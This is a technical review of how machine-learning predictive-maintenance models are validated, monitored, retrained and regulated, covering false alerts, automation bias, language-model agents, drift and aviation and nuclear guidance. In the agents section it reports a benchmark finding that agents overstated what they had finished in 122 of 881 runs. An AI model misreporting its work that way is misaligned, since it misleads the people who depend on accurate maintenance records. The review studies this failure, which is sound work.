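At a false-positive rate of 1%, the invented fleet had about 190 alerts for each damaged gearbox. The analyst would probably examine the 190th alert less carefully than the first. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) reports that maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

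Boeing's catalogue contains thousands of alerts, and Sindewald and colleagues warn that operators become tired and distrustful if nobody retires the outdated ones. For example, the supplier of the 737 MAX valve has redesigned the part that used to tear, so the old alerts are obsolete on modified valves. Boeing is suppressing them for operators that report the modification, which has already taken years. Sindewald and colleagues base their warning about distrust on professional experience and report no measurements of it.

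The Boeing engineers propose a low-effort way to spot bad alerts by counting how often operators accept and complete them, and how often they reject them or let them expire. The worst-performing alerts then get a fuller check of precision and missed faults. This is practical for a large catalogue if someone allows for other reasons alerts are rejected or expire, such as a shortage of parts. But the counts don't measure whether people acted correctly. On G-REDL, engineers investigated the alert, did the work they thought necessary and closed the case, so the alert would have counted as a success.

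Technicians can also rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies, a tendency called automation bias. They may replace a sound part because the model raised an alert, or overlook a damaged one because there was no alert. The second error is the main concern in the debate over advisory models, because technicians may inspect machines without alerts less thoroughly.

Direct experiments on automation bias among maintenance staff are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) summarises some of it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together perform worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) separately measure how often people accept correct advice after a wrong first judgement and how often they keep a correct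 first judgement when the advice is wrong. A mechanic who accepts every alert gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second. These findings don't establish a rate of automation bias for mechanics, but they are a good reason not to assume that adding a qualified person makes a model safer.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations speed up diagnosis. If an alert comes with the explanation "repeated knocks at 236 per second, the outer-race rate", a technician can look for those knocks in the spectrum and knows which part to examine. If the model has instead reacted to a loose sensor, the explanation may expose the mistake.

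But a plausible explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing. In experiments on human–AI teams, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice whether or not it is correct, as Kim reports.

Explanations that make technicians more likely to accept both true and false alerts can help or harm, depending on how often the model is right. Suppose that technicians accept 70% of true alerts and 30% of false ones without explanations, and 90% and 70% with them. If 80 of 100 alerts are true, explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 70 to 78. If only 20 are true, the number falls from 70 to 42, because technicians act on four more real faults but also carry out 32 more unnecessary repairs. An operator might accept the extra repairs to catch more faults in a critical gearbox. But there is no such benefit when an explanation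 wrongly persuades a technician that an alert is harmless, as the rotor-head replacement helped to do on G-REDL.

An explanation is probably safer if it shows evidence that the reader can check. Kim tested a version of this idea on seven large language models, which diagnosed Case Western bearings and then received wrong advice. The models abandoned a correct diagnosis less often, by 25 percentage points on average (95% interval 11 to 41), when they saw the knock rates expected for each fault and how strongly each one appeared in the signal, rather than only a general summary of the vibration. Merely regrouping measurements from a simulated chemical plant by subsystem brought no clear benefit. Technicians may respond differently from language models, so the experiment still needs to be repeated with people.

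### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs tools, for instance to fetch sensor data, search repair records or draft a work order. It could shorten the waits for review and diagnosis, but it also adds another step at which a correct alert can get lost.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 141 requests about cooling and ventilation equipment in data centres. In one, the agent has to forecast a chiller's energy use for a certain week. The chiller was off in the days before, so the right answer is that there is not enough data. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. Two smaller models did well at finding sensor data but completed only 2 and 7 of 36 work-order tasks. An automated review of 881 runs found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had finished, which would be dangerous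 in a maintenance record.

GPT-4.1 is far behind today's models, so the 65% result is weak evidence about current agents. Results also depended on the task. In additional tests, the agents completed 27% of tasks about faults in a metro train's compressor, but nearly all of the 42 tasks from a system in production use. An expert judged more than 90% of the answers to those 42 tasks correct. This is the study's closest evidence to a field test, but it measures the quality of answers and not whether they led to repairs or prevented failures.

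Newer benchmarks are harder or more specialised. AssetOpsBench has grown to 467 tasks, and *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that failures cluster where an agent must count across documents, combine sources or work out how pieces of equipment are connected. *PHMForge* (2026) gives agents 39 working diagnostic and maintenance tools, sometimes without specifying which ones a task needs. The tools run real algorithms because, when a dummy tool returns a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the agent or the tool failed. The paper describes whether agents are reliable enough to act on such equipment as an open question. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) studies inefficient diagnosis in a simulated appliance. Efficiency also matters for safety because every unnecessary test uses up warning time.

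Kim examined whether placing a language model above an existing model improves the diagnosis, a more practical question for an operator that already has a good model. Seven recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. They could use the prediction of what Kim calls the specialist, a simple statistical model trained for the task.

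| Source of the diagnosis | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models with the specialist's prediction | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 92.8% |

The specialist's predictions helped the language models, but the operator would have done better to use the specialist alone. The main error was failing to adopt correct predictions. In 295 cases, the specialist was right and the language model's first answer was wrong, and the final answer stayed wrong in 140 of them. The opposite error, replacing a correct answer with a wrong prediction, occurred in 15 of 99 cases.

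Telling the models to weigh both sources and defer to neither did not raise accuracy. Also reminding them of their own first diagnosis lowered accuracy to 72.2%, because they stuck to that diagnosis more often. Individual models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the specialist's corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers but accepted none of the corrections.

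The experiment is limited because Kim chose a specialist that made enough errors to study, told the models in the prompt that its prediction was not physical evidence, and used a simulated plant. On real bearing recordings, most comparisons showed no clear difference between the combination and the better source alone. More reasoning effort made the models more accurate on their own but did not clearly close the gap. An operator should therefore compare any agent with the validated model it sits above, and let the technician see that model's alert directly. If the agent can add information but cannot close an alert, its most common error in this experiment cannot hide a fault that the model has found.

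### Testing people and the model together

Separate tests of the model, the software and the staff don't show how often the whole process works. Suppose the model flags 95% of faults in time, the data arrive in 98% of cases, an analyst reads the alert soon enough in 95%, the diagnosis is right in 90%, and the helicopter stops flying in time in 95%. If the steps are independent, the process prevents

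0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 76%

of the failures. A perfect model would raise this to 80%. Better diagnosis, right in 98% of cases, would raise it to 82%.

An operator can run drills to measure how often alerts actually lead to repairs. A small team replays recordings from physical fault tests through the normal ground station, and the usual staff respond. Someone outside the maintenance team monitors the helicopter's real data throughout and stops the drill before anyone dismantles a healthy gearbox or releases a helicopter for flight based on test data. The drills should include true alerts, false alerts with convincing explanations, damage that the model misses, a data card whose alerts don't appear, and a day when the specialist is away.

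| What to measure | What a poor result would mean |
|---|---|
| Damaged machines stopped before the unsafe point | The process does not support the credit, however good the model is |
| Time taken by each step, including the slowest cases | The review interval or the staffing has to change |
| True alerts that staff dismiss | Instructions or evidence are unclear, or trust is too low |
| False alerts that lead to repairs | Staff follow the model too readily |
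| Damage that staff find when the model is silent | The backup inspections are weaker than the safety assessment assumes |
| Missing data that staff notice | A blank screen passes for a healthy machine |

Some teams should work without the model, some with its alerts, and some with alerts and explanations. The operator can then see whether staff using the model do better than either staff or the model alone, and whether the explanations help.

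As with fault tests, 22 successful drills out of 22 are needed to show with 90% confidence that the process fails in at most 10% of cases. If one experienced team does all 22, the result applies mainly to that team, so the drills should cover different bases and shifts. People who suspect a drill probably read alerts faster than usual, so the operator should compare response times in drills with those for real alerts.

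## Monitoring, retraining and change control after approval

Fault tests, service data and drills describe a model, a fleet and a maintenance team at one point in time. All three keep changing after approval, and the evidence gradually stops fitting the machine, a problem known as drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, distinguishes data drift from concept drift.

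Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as when a helicopter moves from short training flights to long offshore flights at high power. Concept drift is a change in the correct output for the same inputs. For example, bearings from a new supplier might crack beneath the surface before they flake. A vibration level that used to indicate a sound bearing could then also come from a cracked one, and nothing in the incoming data would look unusual.

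### How a validated model stops being valid

Sensors age, and mechanics replace them. Mountings loosen, machines wear, and operators change routes and loads. Parts also move between machines. A gearbox from another helicopter has its own healthy vibration level, so an alert limit learnt on the old gearbox may not suit it. EASA expects companies to consider procedures for such transfers when they seek a credit. The FAA suggests tracking or separating parts that can move between monitored and unmonitored aircraft.

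Changing suppliers can undermine both the model and the safety objectives. A company that claims relief because damage is rare has to describe the manufacturing, quality and maintenance controls that will keep damage rare throughout the product's life. If one of those controls changes, the company has to justify the claim again.

Using the model changes the data available for retraining, because the early repairs it prompts keep later stages of damage out of new recordings. A damaged bearing that the model missed stays recorded as healthy until someone finds the damage, so developers who retrain on uncorrected records train the model to repeat its mistakes.

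Drift is hard to tell apart from wear. The model in *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* may respond to a drifting sensor or a change of material as well as to real degradation. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) notes that anomaly detectors' errors under new operating conditions can also look exactly like faults.

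### How a new sensor shifts the healthy baseline

In the fault-test example, the indicator averaged 12 for damaged gearboxes, with a standard deviation of 2, and the alert limit was 6. Suppose that healthy gearboxes average 3, with a standard deviation of 0.85, and that the indicator is proportional to the strength of the vibration. A mechanic then replaces the sensor on one helicopter with a slightly different one:

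| Sensor | Healthy average | Damaged average | False alerts a year, with one check a day | Chance of missing damage at one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 12.0 | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| 30% more sensitive | 3.9 | 15.6 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 20% less sensitive | 2.4 | 9.6 | almost 0 | 1.2% |

The more sensitive sensor is easy to notice, because this one helicopter now produces more false alerts than the whole fleet of 100 did before. The less sensitive sensor is more dangerous because the monitoring seems to have improved when false alerts stop, even though the average reading from damaged parts is now only 2.25 standard deviations above the limit. With seven tests, that margin had to be at least 2.76 to support the claim of 90% detection, so the tests no longer support it.

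A single reading does not reveal the weaker sensor, because the healthy average fell by only 0.6 and individual readings normally scatter by 0.85. The average of 20 independent readings scatters by only 0.19, so comparing averages would show the change. A feature such as kurtosis would not have changed, because its formula divides out signal strength.

After a sensor is replaced, measuring a new baseline and resetting the limit is safe only if the gearbox is healthy. Suppose the software sets the limit at twice the baseline, and early damage has already raised the reading from 3 to 5. The new limit is then 10 instead of 6, and the chance of missing the damage at the stage where the software is claimed to detect it rises from 0.1% to 16%. A mechanic should therefore inspect the gearbox before anyone resets its baseline, and test the new sensor with a known vibration.

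*Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that blade-load signals from Vestas wind turbines changed substantially in the years before 2018, probably because someone had recalibrated the sensors. The researchers had to pick out stable periods before they could measure real degradation, and their full selection process left 35 turbines.

### Monitoring step by step

The operator first checks that the data are complete. EASA suggests a target of more than one complete data set per flight hour on each helicopter. The software should compare the recording times with the hours flown, a comparison that would have exposed the data-card fault on G-REDL. This check cannot detect data that are complete but wrong.

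Monitoring should also cover the sensors. Built-in tests can find a dead sensor, and software can check for a signal that is flat, cut off at its maximum or missing the vibration that a turning shaft always produces. A sensor that has lost 20% of its sensitivity might still pass all of these checks. Filters for bad data can also reject the first knocks of a damaged bearing, so the operator should store and review rejected recordings instead of deleting them.

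The software then looks for inputs outside the validated range, most simply by comparing speed, load and temperature with the conditions covered in the tests. *TARD* (2025) separates these operating conditions from the sensor measurements. If the measurements change while the conditions stay the same, the cause is more likely to be a fault or a bad sensor.

Statistical drift detectors compare a recent batch of data with a reference batch. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared several detectors by their false alarms over 30 days without drift and the share of drift days they detected. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised few false alarms and detected up to 90% of drift days. Maximum mean discrepancy also raised very few false alarms, but with its default settings it detected almost no drift. A detector that raises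 few alarms may therefore be missing drift, so the operator should test it with artificial drift. The drift in this comparison was itself artificial, and the detection rates may not hold for vibration recordings.

Alert rates are easy to track but are a poor measure of missed faults. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, the invented fleet's total would fall only from about nine alerts a year to seven if the model stopped detecting damage altogether, and that drop could easily be chance. Four months without any alert would be stronger evidence of a problem, because it would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. An unexpected rise is usually noticeable sooner, especially if the operator counts alerts by helicopter, base and software version.

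Teardown findings are the only direct check on missed damage, and they arrive slowly. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 70% and there were two faults a year, the model would miss 0.6 a year on average, and the operator would need five years for a 95% chance of seeing even one miss. A model that still had 95% sensitivity would have a 39% chance of at least one miss in the same period, so one miss doesn't prove the model has got worse. Sharing findings between operators shortens the wait. The FAA expects operators without a formal surveillance system to report both missed faults and detections that a workshop could not confirm.

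Because real faults are rare, the operator should also test the model with known ones. Technicians can replay stored recordings of damaged gearboxes through the ground software every month, and apply a known vibration to the housing to test the sensor. These tests reveal broken software and weak sensors, but not a new kind of damage that leaves no signal.

### One model on four years of plant data

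*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) shows that a stable false-alarm rate can be misleading. The researchers trained a model on normal readings taken in 2015 from 51 sensors and actuators in a small working water-treatment plant, where experimenters also staged cyberattacks. They set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms in 0.1% of ten-second periods, or about one every three hours.

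The model raised three to four alarms an hour on attack-free data from 2017, roughly ten times the intended rate. The same few sensors repeatedly caused these alarms. The researchers then tried resetting the 2015 model's limit with 2017 data and, separately, training a new model on the 2017 data. Both approaches held the intended false-alarm rate on the 2019 recordings but failed to detect the attacks effectively.

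An operator watching only the alarm rate would have concluded that both remedies had worked. The study is limited as evidence about maintenance because it covers attacks rather than wear. The 2019 sensor recordings contain only 11 attacks, and the original model had detected only 20 of 41 in 2015. The model's alarm rule also responds to sudden jumps in the score, so it would be poorly suited to detecting slowly growing damage.

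### Retraining is a change to an approved system

A retrained model can have the same name, inputs and screen as the old one and still miss different faults. The operator and the supplier should therefore treat it as a modified part:

1. Fix the version. The supplier stores the model together with its training data, signal-processing code, alert limit and software libraries. Every prediction carries the version number, as in the steel-plant system that Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025), in *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, describe.

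2. Assess the impact. The team lists what has changed and which evidence depended on it. The FAA requires a procedure for analysing the impact of changes to the monitored fleet.

3. Run a protected regression test. The new version has to detect every stored fault that the old one detected, separately for each failure mode. The test needs recent recordings too. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) found that ordinary cross-validation overestimates performance because it does not account properly for sensor drift.

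4. Repeat the shadow run. Both versions process the same live data, and only the old one affects maintenance. The team can concentrate on the cases where they disagree, though it still has to check some where both find nothing.

5. Keep a way back. The old version stays installed and ready for use, and someone has practised the switch. Going back cures a bad update. It does not cure drift, because the old version is the one that no longer fitted.

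The amount of new evidence should depend on the change. The scale below is an illustration, not a regulator's requirement:

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Same model on a new computer | Stored recordings give the same scores |
| New alert limit | False-alert rate, and detection margins in all stored fault tests |
| New type of sensor | Healthy baseline and signal quality on the aircraft, and some fault tests |
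| Same design trained on new data | Full regression test and shadow run |
| Bearing from a new supplier | Damage growth and detectability, probably with new physical tests |
| New kind of model | The whole demonstration |

Frequent retraining weakens the regression test. If a flawed process produces a new version every month, each version misses 10% of faults, and the results are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the year's 12 versions detects all 22 stored faults. Developers also learn which stored faults are difficult and start to design for them. An independent person should therefore withhold some of the recordings from the developers and add new faults as they occur in the fleet.

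### Frozen, periodic or continuous?

A frozen model is the easiest to defend, because every test result applies to the version in service. Its weakness is that it cannot adapt as the machine changes. The water-treatment model would have become unusable within two years if it had been frozen.

Periodic retraining is the usual industrial practice, according to *When to Retrain* (2026). *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on estimating quantities in process plants, suggests daily or weekly updates where drift is slow. Alternatively, it suggests retraining when a warning measure stays above its limit for several periods in a row.

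Bayram and colleagues show that updating can work well. At a Swedish steelworks, their model uses the first two minutes of a vacuum-pump cycle to predict the lowest pressure the pump will reach. When retrained after detected drift, the model explained about 94% of the variation in that pressure, and they report a 12% improvement over a model that never changed. With updates at fixed intervals, it explained about 92%. However, each pump cycle lasts at most 20 minutes, so predictions can be checked almost immediately, whereas the gearbox fleet has only two faults a year to check predictions against.

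Retraining also takes time and money. *When to Retrain* notes that most research assumes that updates take effect immediately. For a safety-critical model, a new shadow run can take months, during which the operator still needs the old inspections. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compared policies on 13 data streams. Policies that retrained tended to lead when retraining was cheap. When it cost more, a policy that could also raise an alert or return to the old version beat three simpler policies on four streams. But on the stream chosen to test recovery from corrupted data, that policy returned to the old version and still lost to policies that retrained.

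Continuous learning is the most far-reaching approach, because the model adjusts itself during use. It can respond quickly to new conditions, which is useful because no operator can test every combination of load, weather and machine in advance. *TARD* adapts in this way without labelled faults. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates a diagnostic model using only the new samples it classifies as reliable. On gearbox and motor data, the method was more accurate than those it was compared with.

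The danger is that the model learns damage as normal. Suppose that a gearbox's baseline starts at 3 and moves 2% of the way towards each hourly reading, and the software raises an alert when a reading is more than 3 above the baseline. Damage raises the reading by 0.05 an hour. The baseline follows, and the gap between them levels off at

0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5

so the alert never comes, even when the reading reaches 12 after 180 hours. A fixed limit of 6 would have raised the alert after about 60 hours. Choosing reliable samples helps only if the method recognises early damage, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve.

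A continuously learning model keeps changing after it is tested, so the exact version in use next week will be untested. A frozen model with occasional, fully tested updates is therefore the safer choice for a maintenance credit. An adaptive model can still run beside it, provided that it can add alerts but not cancel any.

### Change plans agreed in advance

A company can try to avoid a new approval for each update by agreeing a change plan with the regulator. The plan would state which parts of the model may change, which data developers may use, which tests each version must pass, and when the operator must return to an earlier version. US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve such plans for medical devices since 2022.

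Under EASA's helicopter guidance, a company whose monitoring supports an operational rule has to justify both the initial alerting criteria and the process for adjusting them in service. EASA also allows limits learnt for an individual helicopter, so an approval can cover the method for setting a limit rather than the limit itself. For the period after approval, the guidance describes regular performance reviews and a controlled process for changing the criteria.

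None of this gives advance permission to retrain a neural network, and neither does the FAA's circular on aircraft health monitoring. It is unclear whether any industrial regulator has accepted a full retraining plan for a safety-critical maintenance model. A company should assume that each retrained version needs the regulator's agreement unless its approval explicitly says otherwise.

### Fallback when monitoring is lost

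If monitoring data are missing, an operator may plan for technicians to return to the manual task. EASA expects companies to limit how long each monitoring function may be unavailable. If the function supports a maintenance credit, they should also consider specifying another way to monitor the part.

Changing back to the original inspection interval is difficult because an inspection may already be overdue. In the gearbox example, the plug-inspection interval drops from 100 flight hours back to 25, so if the monitoring fails 60 hours after the last inspection, the next one is already 35 hours overdue. The time when the next ten-hour review would be due is a natural deadline for that inspection, because until then the helicopter has gone no longer without a review than the approval allows.

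A failure of the ground software affects every helicopter at once. If inspections are spread evenly over the 100-hour interval, 75 of the 100 helicopters have flown more than 25 hours since their last inspection. At 500 flight hours a year, ten hours take about a week, so mechanics would have to do 75 inspections that week. The operator needs enough people and tools for this, or a plan to ground some of the fleet.

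Voluntary guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and partners in six other countries supports setting the trigger in advance. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. It recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when a model's performance or safety falls too low, and warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

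### Ground software, data and model integrity

Many monitoring systems run on ordinary office computers, which can change with any update. EASA wants the company to specify the computer configurations for which it guarantees performance, or to give operators tests that show whether their computers are suitable. It also expects an installation check that operators can repeat after a change of operating system, processor or software version. For a neural network, the check should include the scores, because different processors and libraries round numbers differently. A score of 5.999 on one computer could become 6.001 on another and cross the alert limit.

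EASA suggests protecting data files with a cyclic redundancy check, a short number calculated from the file's contents. If a transfer error changes the file, the number almost certainly no longer matches. The check does not stop an attacker, who can change the file and calculate a new number. A digital signature, which requires a secret key to create, gives better protection for recordings and model files.

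An attacker can also compromise a model through its retraining data. Relabelling a few damaged bearings as healthy in the maintenance records can make the next version miss that damage, even if the model file is secure. The supplier therefore has to control access to the training data and labels as strictly as access to the model. Testing each new version on a protected regression set, stored separately, gives the supplier a second chance to detect the change.

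CISA recommends sending data out of the plant's control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. A maintenance model only needs to read data, so this restriction hardly limits it. CISA's guidance also recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, and using contracts that require suppliers to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice. In the guidance's fictional example of a model for an industrial generator, the only risk listed is that staff replace equipment too early. An operator who copies that example should add the more dangerous risk that the model misses a failure.

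## What regulators require and what they have accepted

Few binding rules deal specifically with machine learning in maintenance. The main exception is the European Union's general law on AI, and most other documents on the subject are proposals or voluntary guidance. Operators more often face an older rule that requires an inspection or a calibration, which the regulator may let them replace with monitoring. EASA's vibration guidance and the FAA's circular on aircraft health monitoring both allow for this kind of substitution. Two US regulators have also published detailed decisions on monitoring, one for nuclear instruments and one for railway track, but neither decision approved a machine-learning model.

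### When a maintenance model is "high-risk" in the EU

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding, and its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A maintenance model can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

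A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails or malfunctions. A model that helps a gas company order compressor bearings in good time probably doesn't qualify. If the company uses the same model to postpone inspections of the compressor, a missed fault could kill someone, and the argument for treating the model as high-risk is much stronger. The Act has no concept like the maintenance credit, so the company has to make this judgement itself. Lawyers could also dispute whether a model on the operator's server is a component of the compressor. For infrastructure, a supplier may argue that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares information for a human assessment, but has to document its reasons.

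Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must have a risk-management process, suitable training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act does not set a maximum rate of missed faults.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for infrastructure and from 2 August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so suppliers should check the date in the current consolidated text of the law. A system in service before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Suppliers will therefore have to decide whether retraining a model counts as such a change.

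The Act leaves aircraft, trains and marine equipment largely to their own safety laws, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

### EASA's proposal for aviation

In November 2025, the European aviation regulator EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. The specifications would first support the areas of aviation that the Act names and could later extend to others. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The notice isn't binding, and companies can't obtain approval under it.

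EASA set out the thinking behind the specifications in an earlier concept paper on machine learning, which it wrote as a basis for formal rules. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work in a team with a person. A model that recommends an inspection to an engineer would normally be Level 1. The number of objectives a company must meet depends on the risk.

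The company has to show that its training and test data are correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the model will operate. For the gearbox bearing, this would mean accounting for each load range, each base and each bearing supplier. If the operator flew from three bases, a data set from only one of them would not meet this requirement, even with a million recordings.

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned steps that show a company has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model works on new data. Conventional software assurance traces each part of a program to a written requirement. Nobody can do this for the millions of numbers inside a neural network, so the company has to control the data, the training and the tests instead.

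The human-factors part of the paper covers explanations for the user, how people and AI share work, and what happens when either makes a mistake. These topics require evidence about the alert screen as well as the model behind it. A human-factors review should look for failures like the one on G-REDL, where the ground software hid 667 warnings from the staff.

Two of the paper's worked examples concern maintenance: using an aircraft's history to decide when to inspect it for corrosion, and looking for damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. The corrosion example comes close to a maintenance credit because it would change when inspections take place. However, both examples are demonstrations rather than approvals, and EASA applied its guidelines to them only partially.

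Following the paper is voluntary, though EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects. A helicopter company that followed all of it would still need the fault tests in the vibration guidance to get a maintenance credit.

### Guidance for nuclear plants, ships and industrial safety systems

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges nuclear plants against a set of general safety assessment principles. In *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), consultants examined for ONR whether these principles also work for machine learning. They concluded that the principles are strong but that the guidance under them needs interpretation and new reasoning. The study is advice to the regulator and places no duty on operators.

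ONR expects two kinds of evidence for computer-based safety systems. The developers must show that they specified, built and tested the system well, which ONR calls production excellence. People independent of the developers then carry out confidence-building measures, such as their own tests and analyses. For a maintenance model, these measures could include testing on the sealed test set that an independent person keeps. The consultants warn that even thorough testing can miss defects between the test cases. They also assume that training ends before the model goes into service.

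Classification societies set technical rules for ships and check that owners follow them. One of these societies, Bureau Veritas, published a voluntary note called *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692) in 2025. Its examples include a model that forecasts marine engine failures from sensor data. The supplier describes the intended operation, assesses the risks and documents the data. It also provides evidence on the model's evaluation, the validation of the system, and monitoring and maintenance in service.

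Bureau Veritas's description of failures is the most useful part for a maintenance model. It distinguishes normal operation from a degraded state, in which the system can continue safely, and a fall-back state, in which other measures have to reduce the risk. An engine model that lost one of several temperature sensors might be in a degraded state. If the whole data link failed, the crew would fall back on manual inspections. The supplier also needs a contingency plan in case the fall-back fails.

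The note does not cover language models or the integration of machine learning into larger systems. Excluding integration is a serious limitation, because a maintenance model is often one part of a larger engine-monitoring system. The note also defines validation in the narrow machine-learning sense, as comparing configurations to choose the best one, although it has a separate heading for validating the whole system.

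Factories and process plants use functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 for the electronic systems that stop a machine before it hurts someone. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses how AI fits into these standards and sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can use the existing standards for Class I technology. The standards do not fully fit Class II technology, but developers can identify additional methods that would provide the missing evidence. For Class III technology, no known methods are sufficient.

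TR 5469 also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly. Most maintenance models are in the second group. A model that forecasts pump failures does not shut the pump down, but if it misses failures, the shutdown system has to act more often. If engineers designed that system assuming one shutdown a year, they would have to check whether the assumption still holds. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to supply them.

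### Pressure transmitters in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with a case very similar to a maintenance credit, involving the calibration of pressure transmitters. These instruments measure pressure, water level and flow in a reactor, and some trigger its safety systems. Their readings can drift, so technicians traditionally calibrate each one by hand when the reactor stops for refuelling. The plant's licence sets this schedule, so the operator needs a licence amendment to change it.

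Most of these calibrations change nothing. NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006) cites studies in which fewer than 5% of the instruments needed any correction. Calibrating can also damage instruments or leave them wrongly adjusted. And a transmitter that starts to drift just after an outage can give wrong readings until the next one.

In 2000, the NRC accepted the general idea of monitoring transmitters during operation, but it attached 14 requirements for each plant. It reviewed neither of the two algorithms in the application and left the choice to the plants. Shumaker writes in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the industry did not use the approval because it found a few of the requirements too restrictive and expensive. Shumaker works for Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS),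 which submitted a more detailed method in 2020.

#### How the method works

Reactors usually have several transmitters that measure the same quantity. The software averages their readings and calculates how far each one is from the average. Suppose four transmitters show 100.0, 100.2, 99.9 and 102.1. The average is 100.55, and the fourth reading is 1.55 above it. If the limit is 1, an analyst flags that transmitter for a manual calibration at the next outage.

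A drifting transmitter also pulls the average towards itself. If one of n transmitters drifts by d and the others stay correct, its distance from the average is

d · (1 − 1/n)

With a limit of 1, the software detects a drift only when it exceeds 1.33 with four transmitters, or 1.5 with three. With two, both readings differ from the average by the same amount, so the software cannot identify which one is wrong. The method therefore also uses parity space, a technique that gives less weight to readings that disagree with the rest.

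AMS's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021) includes an example from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. Between May 2013 and October 2014, one of four water-level transmitters was outside its limit from startup to shutdown, while the other three stayed within theirs. With manual calibration alone, technicians would have discovered the problem about 18 months later.

#### What NRC asked

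The NRC sent AMS seven requests for more information. The hardest concerned drift that affects all the transmitters in a group. If all four transmitters in a group read 2 units too high, each is still close to the group's average, so the software detects no drift. NRC staff considered the evidence in the application anecdotal and asked how long a group could safely run without a calibration against a known standard.

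AMS responded with an analysis of past data and a "backstop", a maximum period within which technicians must calibrate at least one transmitter in each group. If all four have drifted together, calibrating any one of them will reveal it. If the backstop were three years, a plant that refuels every 18 months would do one routine calibration per group in that time instead of eight. The backstop is an independent check, like the plug inspection that remains in the gearbox example.

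NRC also asked about the range of the readings. A transmitter may stay near normal pressure all year, but its most important function is to trigger a shutdown at a much higher or lower pressure. Agreement at normal pressure does not prove that the reading will be accurate at the shutdown limit. AMS added a procedure to check whether readings over the monitored range give enough assurance of accuracy at that limit. A transmitter that fails this check stays on the old calibration schedule.

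NRC asked AMS for nine reference documents. AMS did not supply seven of them because other companies owned them. Instead, it added summaries to its report and provided other studies that were publicly available.

#### The evidence from Sizewell B

The best data came from Sizewell B, where technicians continued to calibrate transmitters by hand while the monitoring was running. This is similar to a shadow deployment, but with a great advantage over the gearbox example. The technicians also calibrated transmitters that the software had passed, so missed faults did not stay hidden. NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* gives these results:

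| Result | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and manual calibration agreed | 81.8% |
| Monitoring flagged a transmitter that needed no adjustment | 17.7% |
| Manual calibration found a fault that monitoring had missed | 0.5% |

The 0.5% is a share of all calibrations, most of which involved healthy transmitters, so it understates how often the monitoring missed a drifted one. The table does not show how many transmitters had drifted. If 10% had, as calibration data from other plants suggest, 1,000 calibrations would include 100 faults. The monitoring would have missed five of them, so its sensitivity would be 95%. If 2% had drifted, it would have missed five out of 20, and its sensitivity would be 75%.

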